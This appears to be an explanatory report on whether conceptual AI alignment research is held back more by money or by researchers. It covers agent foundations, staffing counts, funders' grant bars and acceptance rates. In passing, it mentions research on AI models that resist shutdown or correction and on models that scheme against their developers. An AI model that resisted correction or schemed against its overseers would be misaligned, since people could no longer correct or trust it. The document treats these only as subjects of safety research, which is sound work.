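# Is conceptual alignment research limited by money or by researchers?

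## The research, its funders, and what it means to be short of money or people

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Most alignment researchers train and test existing models, looking for misbehaviour. A much smaller group does conceptual alignment research, which uses mainly argument and mathematics to find the right concepts, definitions and theorems for aligning AI. These researchers study questions such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. Much of the money for this work comes from philanthropy, and funders and researchers disagree about whether the field is short of money or of people who could do the work well.

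### What conceptual researchers work on

One question in conceptual alignment research is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The standard theory of rational choice has an answer for an agent outside its world, like a person playing a video game. The player knows the available moves, predicts what follows from each, and picks the one with the best expected result. An AI system, however, runs on a computer inside the world it makes predictions about. It is far smaller than that world, and a good enough model of the world would have to include the system itself.

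Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own code, and it decides by proving statements of the form "if I take this one, I get that much". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. So if the program is in fact going to take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. A program that finds a proof of that statement will compare five dollars with nothing and take the five, which makes the statement true. Logicians can build programs that behave this way without any error in the reasoning. The problem is the lack of a definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise" that works for something that is part of the world it is reasoning about. The example appears in *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. In *Resolution has a new Agent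 Foundations team*, Gillen still recommends the series as the best account of why anyone would do this research.

Another question is how a system that rewrites itself or builds its own successors could make sure that the new version keeps the old version's goals. An obvious rule is to accept a successor only after proving that whatever it proves is true. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so under this rule a system could not approve an exact copy of itself, let alone a better one. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists work on this problem under the name "tiling agents".

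Both questions belong to agent foundations, the part of conceptual alignment research that uses mathematics to study what agents, goals and rational choice are. Conceptual research also covers related topics, such as whether a capable system would let people correct it or switch it off, and whether two very different minds would arrive at the same concepts.

The daily work of experimental safety research is quite different from that of conceptual research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples writing code, running experiments, and designing evaluations and red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Someone who wants to know whether a model cheats on coding tests can set it a few hundred of them and count how often it cheats. But the count covers only the models and situations tested. Resolution, a nonprofit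 that launched in June 2026 to do alignment theory on a large scale, describes most of the AI companies' methods as reactive, meaning that they work but give no principled idea of when they will stop working. Theory is supposed to supply reasons for expecting good behaviour in situations that nobody can test beforehand.

The line between the two sorts of work is not sharp. adamShimi (2021) divided the field roughly along it in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead classified research by how its results can be checked. Research is conceptual in his sense if experiments and formal methods don't help much with the checking, and not if they can do most of it. (Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy is only part of this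 category.) The two definitions mostly pick out the same people, but they differ on theorems. A computer can check a proof about agents line by line, so the proof isn't conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, though it is a conceptual question whether the theorem's definition of "agent" captures what people were worried about.

### Why outsiders find the work hard to judge

A field is preparadigmatic when it has no agreed questions, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and it describes conceptual alignment research well.

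Conceptual alignment researchers disagree about how much theory should rely on experiment. Some of them debated this under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a 2024 post in which Ryan Kidd explained a grant to PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety. Nora Ammann, who co-founded the programme and led it until 2024, wrote that many theoretical projects had seemed compelling but came to nothing because they had no experimental feedback to guide them. Its research director, Lucas Teixeira, favoured quick feedback from present-day AI systems. Another researcher, Adam Scholl, asked whether a programme with that preference would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, and Teixeira thought it would have. A similar dispute broke out in June 2026 under *PSA*, a post by Nguyen and Barnett on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence. Both sides used examples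 from the history of other sciences and technologies, including wartime nuclear piles and the radar signature of stealth aircraft, to argue about whether theory can get ahead of experiment.

Work, or a researcher's record, is legible when an outsider can check its quality quickly, through papers, degrees or benchmarks. Someone who builds a better lie detector for language models can report its accuracy, and a reader with no special knowledge can see that 95% beats 80%. A new definition of "goal" has no such score, and its worth shows when other people use it to prove or build something, which may take years. A definition that nobody picks up may be bad or just early. Resolution remarks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

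Insiders have this difficulty too. Kidd helps to run MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, and so sees more proposals and young researchers than almost anyone. But Kidd wrote of speculative basic research, "I don't really know how to evaluate such research myself", and left the choice of projects to PIBBSS. Arb Research says it tries to include early and illegible work but mostly ends up with "legible work on legible problems". Any list or count of conceptual researchers will probably miss some of them for this reason.

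### Who does it

For most of the field's history, the best-known group was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In 2024, as it turned towards advocacy, MIRI announced in its newsletter that it and its agent foundations researchers were parting ways (MIRI, 2024). One reader asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would now earn a living. These two have since joined a new team at Resolution with Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. The five plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior researchers later.

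The other groups are no bigger. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active organisations under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two, and Orthogonal with one. It lists the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, under "theoretical AI safety research", with four people. McAleese estimates that technical AI safety had about 620 full-time staff in September 2025, so the eight people in agent foundations groups made up a little over 1% of the field. Adding Resolution's five brings the agent foundations total to thirteen, if nothing else has changed.

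Some people also do this work outside such organisations. Nguyen and Barnett mention some agent foundations work at Google DeepMind, and scattered researchers who are independent or at universities. Vincent Conitzer's FOCAL lab at Carnegie Mellon works on the foundations of decision and game theory for advanced machine agents. Arb Research also names the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who designs preferences that would keep agents from resisting shutdown, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised agents.

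How many are there in total? Arb Research gives rough staffing figures for each line of research, in full-time equivalents. Eight entries in its survey count fairly clearly as conceptual or mathematical:

| Line of research | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (inferring goals whatever hardware a mind runs on) | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a training method is safe in the limit) | 5–10 |
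| Heuristic explanations (ARC's work) | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 1–10 |
| Other work on corrigibility | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

These figures add up to between 14 and 73. The sum leaves out agent foundations proper, for which the survey gives no figure, and counts some people twice, such as John Wentworth and David Lorell, who appear under more than one heading. A reasonable estimate is a few dozen full-time researchers, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

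The counts have other weaknesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. The table lists Apart Research twice, with different numbers. A commenter pointed out that the method counts only people employed at AI safety organisations, so it leaves out academics and others who do the work without the label. That omission matters more for conceptual research than for most other kinds, because so many conceptual researchers work alone.

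The number also depends on how the work is defined. In response to Nguyen and Barnett's "almost nobody", one researcher estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. That estimate includes a lot of experimental research, such as interpretability and studies of how models generalise, so it does not contradict the smaller one.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving across all causes in 2025, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical AI safety team's share at $150 million or more. Neither figure shows how much went to conceptual research.

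In 2026 the funder made a single grant of about that size to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks it down into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Not all of this is money for conceptual work, since Resolution also runs experiments, plans to spend heavily on computing, and has five people on its agent foundations team. Still, it is probably the largest sum ever given to an organisation with a theoretical focus in this field.

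The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, many of them to individual researchers without an employer, and takes applications all year round. It has typically paid stipends of around $100,000 a year, so a million dollars funds about ten years of one person's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports several lines of theoretical research. Arb Research lists the fund among the backers of the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would define what it means for two of them to be aligned.

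Some donors use regranting, in which they give individuals a budget to award on their own judgement. Kidd's grant to PIBBSS was a regrant made through the platform Manifund. It was for $25,000, the minimum the project had asked for. Kidd said one reason for the grant was that large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. Resolution's grant also includes a small regranting budget, part of which is for alignment research at other organisations.

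Governments, especially the British one, have started funding this research more recently. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and several of the team's members later founded Resolution. The institute and another British agency, ARIA, are both listed among the funders of the learning-theoretic agenda. ARIA has also joined Google DeepMind and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. That call funds research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together, only some of which is conceptual. The foundation also gave Conitzer's lab $500,000 for 2021 to 2025.

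AI companies mostly pay for safety research by employing researchers, most of whom run experiments. Their money may soon reach outside groups through philanthropy. Resolution expects large new sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

### From application to decision

Coefficient Giving's open call for technical AI safety is an example of the ordinary route to funding. The applicant first sends a 300-word expression of interest and, according to the grants directory Granted AI, gets an answer within two weeks. If the answer is favourable, the applicant writes a full proposal, and the decision follows about two months later. The call includes "conceptual clarity on AGI risks and novel alignment agendas". But Coefficient Giving also asks that research be on large language models or carry over to them, so a mathematician working on the five-and-ten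 problem would have to explain how the work applies to those models.

A grantmaker finds, assesses and recommends grants on a donor's behalf. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that only a few dozen people in the world do this for AI safety. The grantmaker reads the proposal, may speak to the applicant and to people who know the work, and judges how much good the grant would do for its cost. The funder then compares this judgment with its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. A funder can therefore reject a proposal while it still has money to give. A rejection may mean that the budget ran out, that the proposal fell below the bar, or that the grantmaker could not tell whether it did.

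Besides taking applications, Coefficient Giving's staff look for projects themselves and encourage people to found new organisations. Resolution's $160 million was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, which is less time than the open call takes to process a much smaller request. Its founders' records were about as easy to assess as any in this field, since they had led research at the UK AI Security Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, or had given up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

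### What it means for one thing to be the limit

When people call a field "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained", they mean that a little more of that input, with the others held fixed, would add more to useful research than a little more of any other. A field with very few researchers may therefore still be funding-constrained, if there isn't enough money to pay them all.

A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose that a year of useful research needs one capable person and one salary of $100,000, and that neither is any use without the other. With a budget M, a cost per researcher c and a number N of capable people willing to work, the number actually at work is the smaller of M/c and N. Here are three versions with six capable people in each:

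| Budget | Salaries it covers | Researchers at work | After adding $100,000 | After adding one capable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| $400,000 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| $600,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose six capable people are available and each salary is $100,000. With a budget of $1 million, all six are hired and $400,000 is left over, so another $100,000 would add nothing, but another capable person could be hired immediately. With $400,000, two of the six go unpaid, and a seventh person would also go unpaid. With $600,000, money and people are both limits, so expanding the research takes both another salary and another person.

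The example holds pay fixed, but in real fields higher pay can attract more people, and this matters a lot for the dispute. Suppose everyone must be paid the same, and six capable people would do the work for $100,000 a year, but ten would do it for $200,000 because four of them currently have better-paid jobs. A funder with $1 million still cannot hire all ten, since at the higher salary the money covers only five. With $2 million it can. Going from six researchers to ten raises the total from $600,000 to $2 million, so more money does buy more research, but each of the extra four researchers costs $350,000. Someone who says the field is short of people and someone who says it pays too little could both be right about this situation.

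Resolution is partly in this position. It offers salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it won't match the equity that a leading AI company can offer. Part of its second $52 million depends on success in hiring, so neither Resolution nor its funder seems to have assumed that the money would be enough to hire the people it needs.

Whether funders report a shortage of money or of people also depends on their funding bar. The example treats applicants as either capable or not, but in practice funders judge the expected value of each applicant's work. Suppose a funder expects a seventh applicant's work to be worth a fifth of what the other six produce. A funder with a high bar will reject the applicant and report a shortage of people, while a funder with a lower bar, given the same applications, will accept and may soon report a shortage of money. So a claim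 that there are too few good applicants always assumes a bar, usually an unstated one.

### This year and ten years from now

The number of capable people is more or less fixed this year, but it can grow over ten years, because money can pay for training and the prospect of a career can draw people in. The same field can therefore have different limiting factors in the short run and the long run.

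The funder in the earlier example, with a million dollars a year and six capable researchers, could spend its spare $400,000 on four trainees at $100,000 each. This illustration assumes that training takes three years, half the trainees become capable researchers, and nobody leaves. In year four, there would be eight researchers and money for two trainees. In year seven, there would be nine researchers and money for one trainee. By year ten, the expected number of researchers would be 9.5, and salaries would take up nearly the whole budget, so a field that began with spare money would soon be limited by funding.

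If the same funder had an extra $100,000 a year from the start, this would add no researchers for the first three years, and anyone who looked at the results then would conclude that money was not the problem. But by year ten, the expected number of researchers would be about 10.4 instead of 9.5.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one trainee in ten succeeds, or if the six researchers have no time to teach, funding adds new researchers much more slowly or hardly at all. Much of the disagreement is about how effectively funding can add conceptual researchers, which is an empirical question.

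Whether the short-run or the long-run answer matters more depends partly on whether the field has ten years. Resolution thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the next few years. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and it concedes that this may leave them with fewer opportunities. Gillen writes that agent foundations work, like most safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Someone who expects it in three years should care almost entirely about the short-run answer. But if the research is mostly worth doing in case superintelligence takes longer, as Gillen's view suggests, the long-run answer deserves more weight than the forecasts alone would give it.

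### The two positions

People who think the field is short of researchers say that money for good conceptual research is already available. They expect that funders would make more grants if more applicants met their standards, and that a bigger budget would mostly go unspent or to weaker projects.

Critics of the funders say strong applicants are scarce because of what the funders did or failed to do in earlier years. In their view, people who might have become strong researchers saw short grants, uncertain careers and few mentors, and chose other work. They argue that more money, spent early and steadily, would eventually produce the applicants funders say they are waiting for.

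## What funders have said about the shortage of strong applicants

Since at least 2022, funders have said that they are shorter of good applications than of money. In 2023, after a large donor collapsed, the LTFF said that it needed money, but by 2025 funders were again reporting a shortage of good applications. Nearly all of these statements concern AI safety as a whole or a wider set of causes. The most detailed document that mentions conceptual research is a 2025 call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy steered applicants away from such research.

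### Plenty of money in 2022

In 2022 someone asked on a forum whether the LTFF's high acceptance rate meant that many more people should be applying. One of the fund's managers replied that the fund was "absolutely more restricted by having great grant applications than by money". The LTFF pays for many kinds of work meant to improve the long-term future, and the manager was speaking about all of them, so we can learn very little about agent foundations from the remark.

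Others also had the impression that money was plentiful. Much of the funding for AI safety came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023), a proposal drafted mostly in 2022, described the movement as having a lot to spend and looking for very large projects to fund. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had just announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work on how to think about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AGI Ruin* (2022) that billions of dollars were waiting to go to AI safety, and that they went unspent because the existing options would do no good and might do harm.

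### The shortage of 2023

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund ended with it. The following July, John Wentworth, who researches natural abstractions, published *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023). Wentworth wrote that for several years grantmakers had mostly said they could fund everything they found promising and still have money left, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. Lightspeed Grants had reportedly received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the LTFF, which was funding Wentworth's research, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make.

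Wentworth was passing on what grantmakers had said in conversation and didn't know whether the change would last. But a commenter speaking for the LTFF confirmed that the fund could use more money, and someone from the research organisation FAR said the same about FAR.

Another commenter's explanation was that FTX, which had a lot of money and a low bar for grants, paid for many new projects and encouraged people to join the field. Those people were still in the field when FTX collapsed. Some had been promised grants that never arrived, and some organisations were afraid to spend FTX money they already had, in case the bankruptcy forced them to return it. Other funders then received more applications in their next few grant rounds than they could handle. This is one person's impression, without figures, but it fits the timing. If it is right, roughly a year of easily available funding produced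 a lot of new applicants, some of whom other funders also thought promising. It doesn't show whether any of them wanted to do theory.

According to the same thread, Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar after the collapse because there was less money overall. So a project that would have counted as strong in the summer of 2022 might have counted as weak a year later, even with the same people and plan.

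Even in 2023, not everyone agreed that money was the problem. One commenter asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference and was told that they had too few grantmakers to hand the money out fast enough. Another compared the two funders' AI safety grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, and the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. From this and other evidence, the commenter concluded that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than established organisations. The comparison covers AI safety in general, but many conceptual researchers work alone or on small projects.

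Wentworth also thought that grants for recruiting and training junior people made much less sense while money was short. But a fund that stopped making these grants in 2023 should expect fewer experienced applicants a few years later, and may then report a shortage of talent.

### The 2025 call for proposals

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas and said that it could spend "substantially more depending on the quality of applications received". Open Philanthropy also called the exercise partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and asked people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. These statements suggest that it was not short of money.

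Very little of the call was for theory, though. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the areas as favourites and another three as areas where it would have a high bar. Applicants who were considering more than one area were encouraged to avoid those three. Four of the 21 areas have substantial theoretical content:

| Area | What the research would do | Open Philanthropy's marking |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Use a model's internal workings to estimate the chance of a bad output too rare to find by sampling | Favourite |
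| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Explain why trained models generalise well or badly, and how likely they are to scheme against their developers | None |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Help people think more clearly about future risks and what would avoid them | High bar |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Propose entirely new research agendas | High bar |

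The first two of these are theory about trained neural networks. Only the last two are mainly conceptual, and both have the high bar. The third area with a high bar, designing more transparent kinds of language model, is mostly engineering. Agent foundations is not among the 21 areas. Someone working on the five-and-ten problem could have applied under "new moonshots" or outside the list, but Open Philanthropy said it would prioritize proposals that fitted the list.

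Open Philanthropy still thought theory was important. It wrote that many current safety techniques would probably fail on much more capable systems, and that replacing them seemed to need fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. In a footnote to the original version, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy conceded that preparadigmatic research often takes years or decades to become useful, but added that there might still be enough time. It also admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and said the list was not meant as a ranking of what mattered most.

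There is a reasonable case for the high bar, because anyone can write a few pages on a new approach to superintelligence, most such proposals are probably poor, and a funder with a small staff can't investigate them all. But a funder that sets this bar can't use its applications to measure how many strong conceptual researchers there are. A mathematician with one idea about the nature of goals and another about jailbreaks had good reason to submit the one about jailbreaks. Some people with only the first kind of idea presumably read the advice and didn't apply.

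### More money and the same complaint

Spending has grown quickly since then. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, gave the team's totals for 2024 and 2025 in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). The forecast for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving's May job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). The 2022 figures come from the comments on Wentworth's post.

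| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $5 million | The LTFF's AI safety grants |
| 2022 | Over $70 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $40 million | Grants by Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team |
| 2025 | Over $140 million | Grants by the same team, now at Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 (expected) | About $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's AI grants of all kinds, with money from its main funding partner, Good Ventures |

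The table's rows measure different things, so they don't show a drop between 2022 and 2024 followed by a twenty-five-fold rise. The 2024 and 2025 figures are comparable, and they show the technical team's grants more than tripling in a year. None of the rows shows how much went to conceptual research.

Late in 2025, with its technical grants at this new level, Coefficient Giving repeated the 2022 complaint in stronger terms. The head of its AI governance and policy team wrote that it and other funders "don't receive promising applications for most desirable activities". The examples were policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, information security, tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in real-world use, ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis, incident reporting, and technology for verifying treaties. None of these is conceptual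 alignment research. The remark also comes from an advertisement for a recruiter to find founders for new projects, so the team's head had reason to stress how many projects lacked one.

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving had shifted its emphasis to its own staff. It wrote that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. It had also closed one of its open calls to give staff more time to look for founders themselves. Closing a call makes sense even when good applications are scarce, if most of the applications that arrive are for things the funder doesn't especially want.

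Mendel's account suggests that the supply of strong applicants is less fixed than these complaints imply. As the technical team tripled in size, its grants roughly tripled too, and Mendel thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If the pool of strong applicants were fixed and the team had already been funding most of them, tripling the grants should have lowered that figure. But this is a funder's estimate of its own results, and nobody can yet know how most of those projects will turn out.

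One of Mendel's examples shows how a grantmaker can change the strength of an application. Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged something more ambitious, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They went on to found Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. On paper the same researcher went from a very small request to one a hundred times larger because of who read the first one. (Proving software correct is mathematical, but it isn't conceptual alignment research.)

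A colleague of Mendel's said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory. The colleague also said Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Unlike the earlier statements by funders, this one is partly about theory. The colleague gave no separate figure for theory, which may well have been mostly about neural networks, but the statement is evidence that some fundable theorists were available before anyone at the organisation went looking for them.

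### Yudkowsky's argument that money cannot buy the research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that paying the world's best mathematicians and scientists millions of dollars each to work on alignment wouldn't work. Some people were suggesting at the time that donors do this, and a large enough offer might bring in strong people who would never answer an ordinary call. His argument appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and is specific to the kind of research that conceptual researchers do.

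Yudkowsky argues that we usually recognize geniuses because they work in fields with quick, clear feedback, where other experts can soon see whether a result is good. They might do much less well without that feedback. They also chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, which may not have been the field that most needed it. Yudkowsky considers the ability to notice the real difficulties in alignment rare and does not know how to teach it, so he expects most brilliant people to lack it, as most other people do.

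Yudkowsky therefore expected that these new recruits wouldn't know where the hard parts were or be able to tell good work from bad. He thought the funders wouldn't be able to tell either unless he checked everything himself, which he didn't have the stamina to do. For similar reasons, he thought a billion dollars put into AI safety would produce "mostly noise".

Wentworth made a related argument in reply to a question about government money under the post about funding. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, Wentworth expected that useless projects would make up over 90% of the field. Their leaders would then train newcomers and advise on the next grants, and good researchers would have trouble finding each other. Wentworth saw private funders who understood the problem as much less of a danger, and thought at the time that they needed more money.

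Yudkowsky allowed that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested, and have done the reading. *AGI Ruin* also suggests that funders promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produces good work. Mowshowitz liked the idea but saw a problem. Suppose a year spent on alignment costs a researcher $200,000 in lost salary, and an honest attempt has a one in fifty chance of success. The prize would have to be $10 million for the researcher to break even on average, and 49 out of 50 would get nothing for their year. Someone would also have to recognise the good work.

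Yudkowsky's argument supports the funders' conclusion that more money alone won't help, but it undermines their evidence. When funders say they see few strong applicants, they assume they can recognize a strong one. If Yudkowsky is right that they can't, they may already have turned some down.

### The replies

Colbourn replied to Yudkowsky that someone should run the experiment of offering people like the mathematician Terence Tao perhaps $5 million to work on alignment for a year. A panel of existing alignment researchers would choose whom to invite, because a donor without expertise can't recognise it in others. Colbourn contacted people and organisations who might run such a scheme and found nobody willing.

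The scheme could be worth trying even if Yudkowsky is right about each of these people. If ten of them each have an independent 5% chance of making an important contribution, the chance that at least one will is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Funding all ten would cost $50 million, less than a third of Resolution's grant. But the 5% is made up. If each has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success is about 5%, and nobody has the data to say which individual estimate is closer. When eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), the one comment on this point was "Not sure (what have we tried?)".

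Mowshowitz thought the large payments might also do less harm than smaller grants. He thought twenty-five grants of $200,000 might do more harm than good, by paying for work that speeds up AI or makes people feel safer than they are. One person with $5 million and a lot of individual attention would probably fail too, but might understand the problem well enough not to make it worse. However, a genius who starts thinking about advanced AI might find out how to build it. Mowshowitz considered the main question to be whether this risk outweighed the benefit, and he didn't know the answer. Colbourn also thought the risk was significant.

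The best reply is by ARC founder Paul Christiano, though it addresses Yudkowsky's pessimism in general and not the $5 million offers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most important technical problems, but said society had put very little total effort into alignment. He thought MIRI by itself would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, is therefore only weak evidence that no formula exists.

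Christiano also disputed how rare the necessary ability is. Yudkowsky had taken the fact that nobody else had written a list like his as a sign that nobody else could do the work. Christiano answered that others had no reason to prioritize writing one and were making more careful arguments elsewhere. ARC's report on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows describes at least ten difficulties of the same kind, about half of which are also on Yudkowsky's list. Mowshowitz, who agreed with much of the list, thought people could learn the habit of looking for fatal flaws in a plan. He had learned a good deal of it from Yudkowsky.

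Christiano's reply is a good answer to the claim that almost nobody could do this research, and it makes past failures look less discouraging. It does not address the claim that funders can't recognise good work, which seems to be the strongest part of Yudkowsky's case. Some people also remain pessimistic because of what they have seen. A more recent commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* wrote that pointing people at the problem "just doesn't seem to work", while admitting that this could be a delusion. The same commenter thought that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would come nowhere near a solution. Fairly few people did that research, so Christiano could accept this estimate and still keep most of his argument.

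### Strong by whose standard?

Funders rarely publish their funding bars, but the comments on Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement give some idea of its bar. A commenter who sometimes helps another funder choose grants named five organisations, none of which does mainly conceptual work, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The advertisement's author replied that organisations that perform well might still lack money because they want other donors, are waiting for staff to investigate them, or would do some good with the money but not enough per dollar to clear the bar. So Coefficient Giving, with about a billion dollars to give away in a year, still turns down some spending that it expects to be useful, which may be the right policy if better uses will come along later.

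In 2022 the LTFF manager thought that the main funders in this area had fairly similar bars, at least for small grants. The commenter who described FTX's bar as low evidently disagreed. The disagreement matters because if funders have similar bars, they will probably reject the same applicants and then all report the same shortage.

The bar is also harder to apply to conceptual work. Suppose a grantmaker funds any project with an expected value of at least 2.5, in some unit of useful research. An experimental project will almost certainly produce 3, so it passes. A conceptual project has a small chance of producing 100 and will otherwise produce nothing. If the grantmaker puts that chance at 2%, the expected value is 2 and the project fails, but at 4% the expected value is 4, higher than the experimental project's. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance when judging a new definition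 of agency, so two careful grantmakers could read the same twenty proposals and disagree about whether there were several strong applicants or none.

A shortage in AI safety generally also doesn't have to mean a shortage in agent foundations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviewed about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, found a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Conceptual research could be short of both junior and senior researchers, or it could have capable people who see no point in applying to funders that mostly want experiments. To find out, a funder would need to offer money specifically for conceptual work, explain its standard for good proposals, and report how many it received and how many met that standard. None of the statements above includes such figures.

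## What grant acceptance rates can and cannot show

A funder's acceptance rate is the number of grants it makes divided by the number of applications it receives. The LTFF has reported its rate several times since 2019. Between 2022 and early 2024 the rate roughly halved because the fund had less money. Its managers thought the applicants had got better, though an outsider who saw only the rate might have concluded that they had got worse.

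The LTFF's acceptance rates cover everything it funded, including biosecurity, outreach, AI policy and experiments on models. The fund has not published a separate rate for conceptual research, or for agent foundations within that category.

### The LTFF's figures

Fund managers reject some applications at first glance, usually for having nothing to do with the fund's purpose. The acceptance rate is quite different depending on whether these desk rejections are counted. The figures below for 2019 and 2021 are from *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021), written by the fund's chair at the time. The next row is from the fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the last is from its payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

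| Period | Applications | Accepted | Rate | Rate without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 91 | 13 | 14% | – |
| March 2021 round (forecast) | 129 | 20–30 | 16–23% | 21–31% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | – | 327 paid | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159, of which 141 paid | 19.3% | 23.7% |

Small differences between these rates mean little, because the fund has counted in more than one way. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that it received 878 applications and funded 263 from March 2022 to March 2023, a period within the third row. That is 30%, compared with the row's 37.4%. Withdrawn applications and grants approved but not yet paid could explain a gap of this size. If we also divide grants paid by applications received in the last row, we get 17%. So the rate nearly halved on either count, from 30% to 17% or from 37% to 19%.

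Desk rejections made up about a quarter of applications in the third row and 19% in the fourth. So although one of the managers suspected that spam had helped to lower the acceptance rate, it can't explain much of the fall unless the managers became less willing to desk-reject applications.

The fund doesn't seem to have published an acceptance rate for any period after March 2024, and in August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. EA Funds, which housed the fund, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017. Subtracting the 327 and the 141 leaves about 350 for all the other years. The fund therefore made at most 12 or 13 grants a month after March 2024, and probably fewer, since some of the 350 date from before 2022. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of applications.

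### Why the rate halved

LTFF managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund makes the grant if the average score clears a threshold, which is in practice its funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022. After FTX collapsed and there was less money for this kind of work overall, the fund raised it to 2.5. It had reached 2.9 by August 2023 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, peaked around September.

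The first of these increases raised the fund's bar enough to rule out, by the fund's estimate, 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. In July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring. It put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold until it knew how much it could raise. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session with most of the fund's managers, Zhang (2023) explained that they were keeping these applications while waiting for money and trying to interest other funders in them. Some applicants didn't know about the hold. One who had applied in April and emailed twice was still waiting for a reply about four months later.

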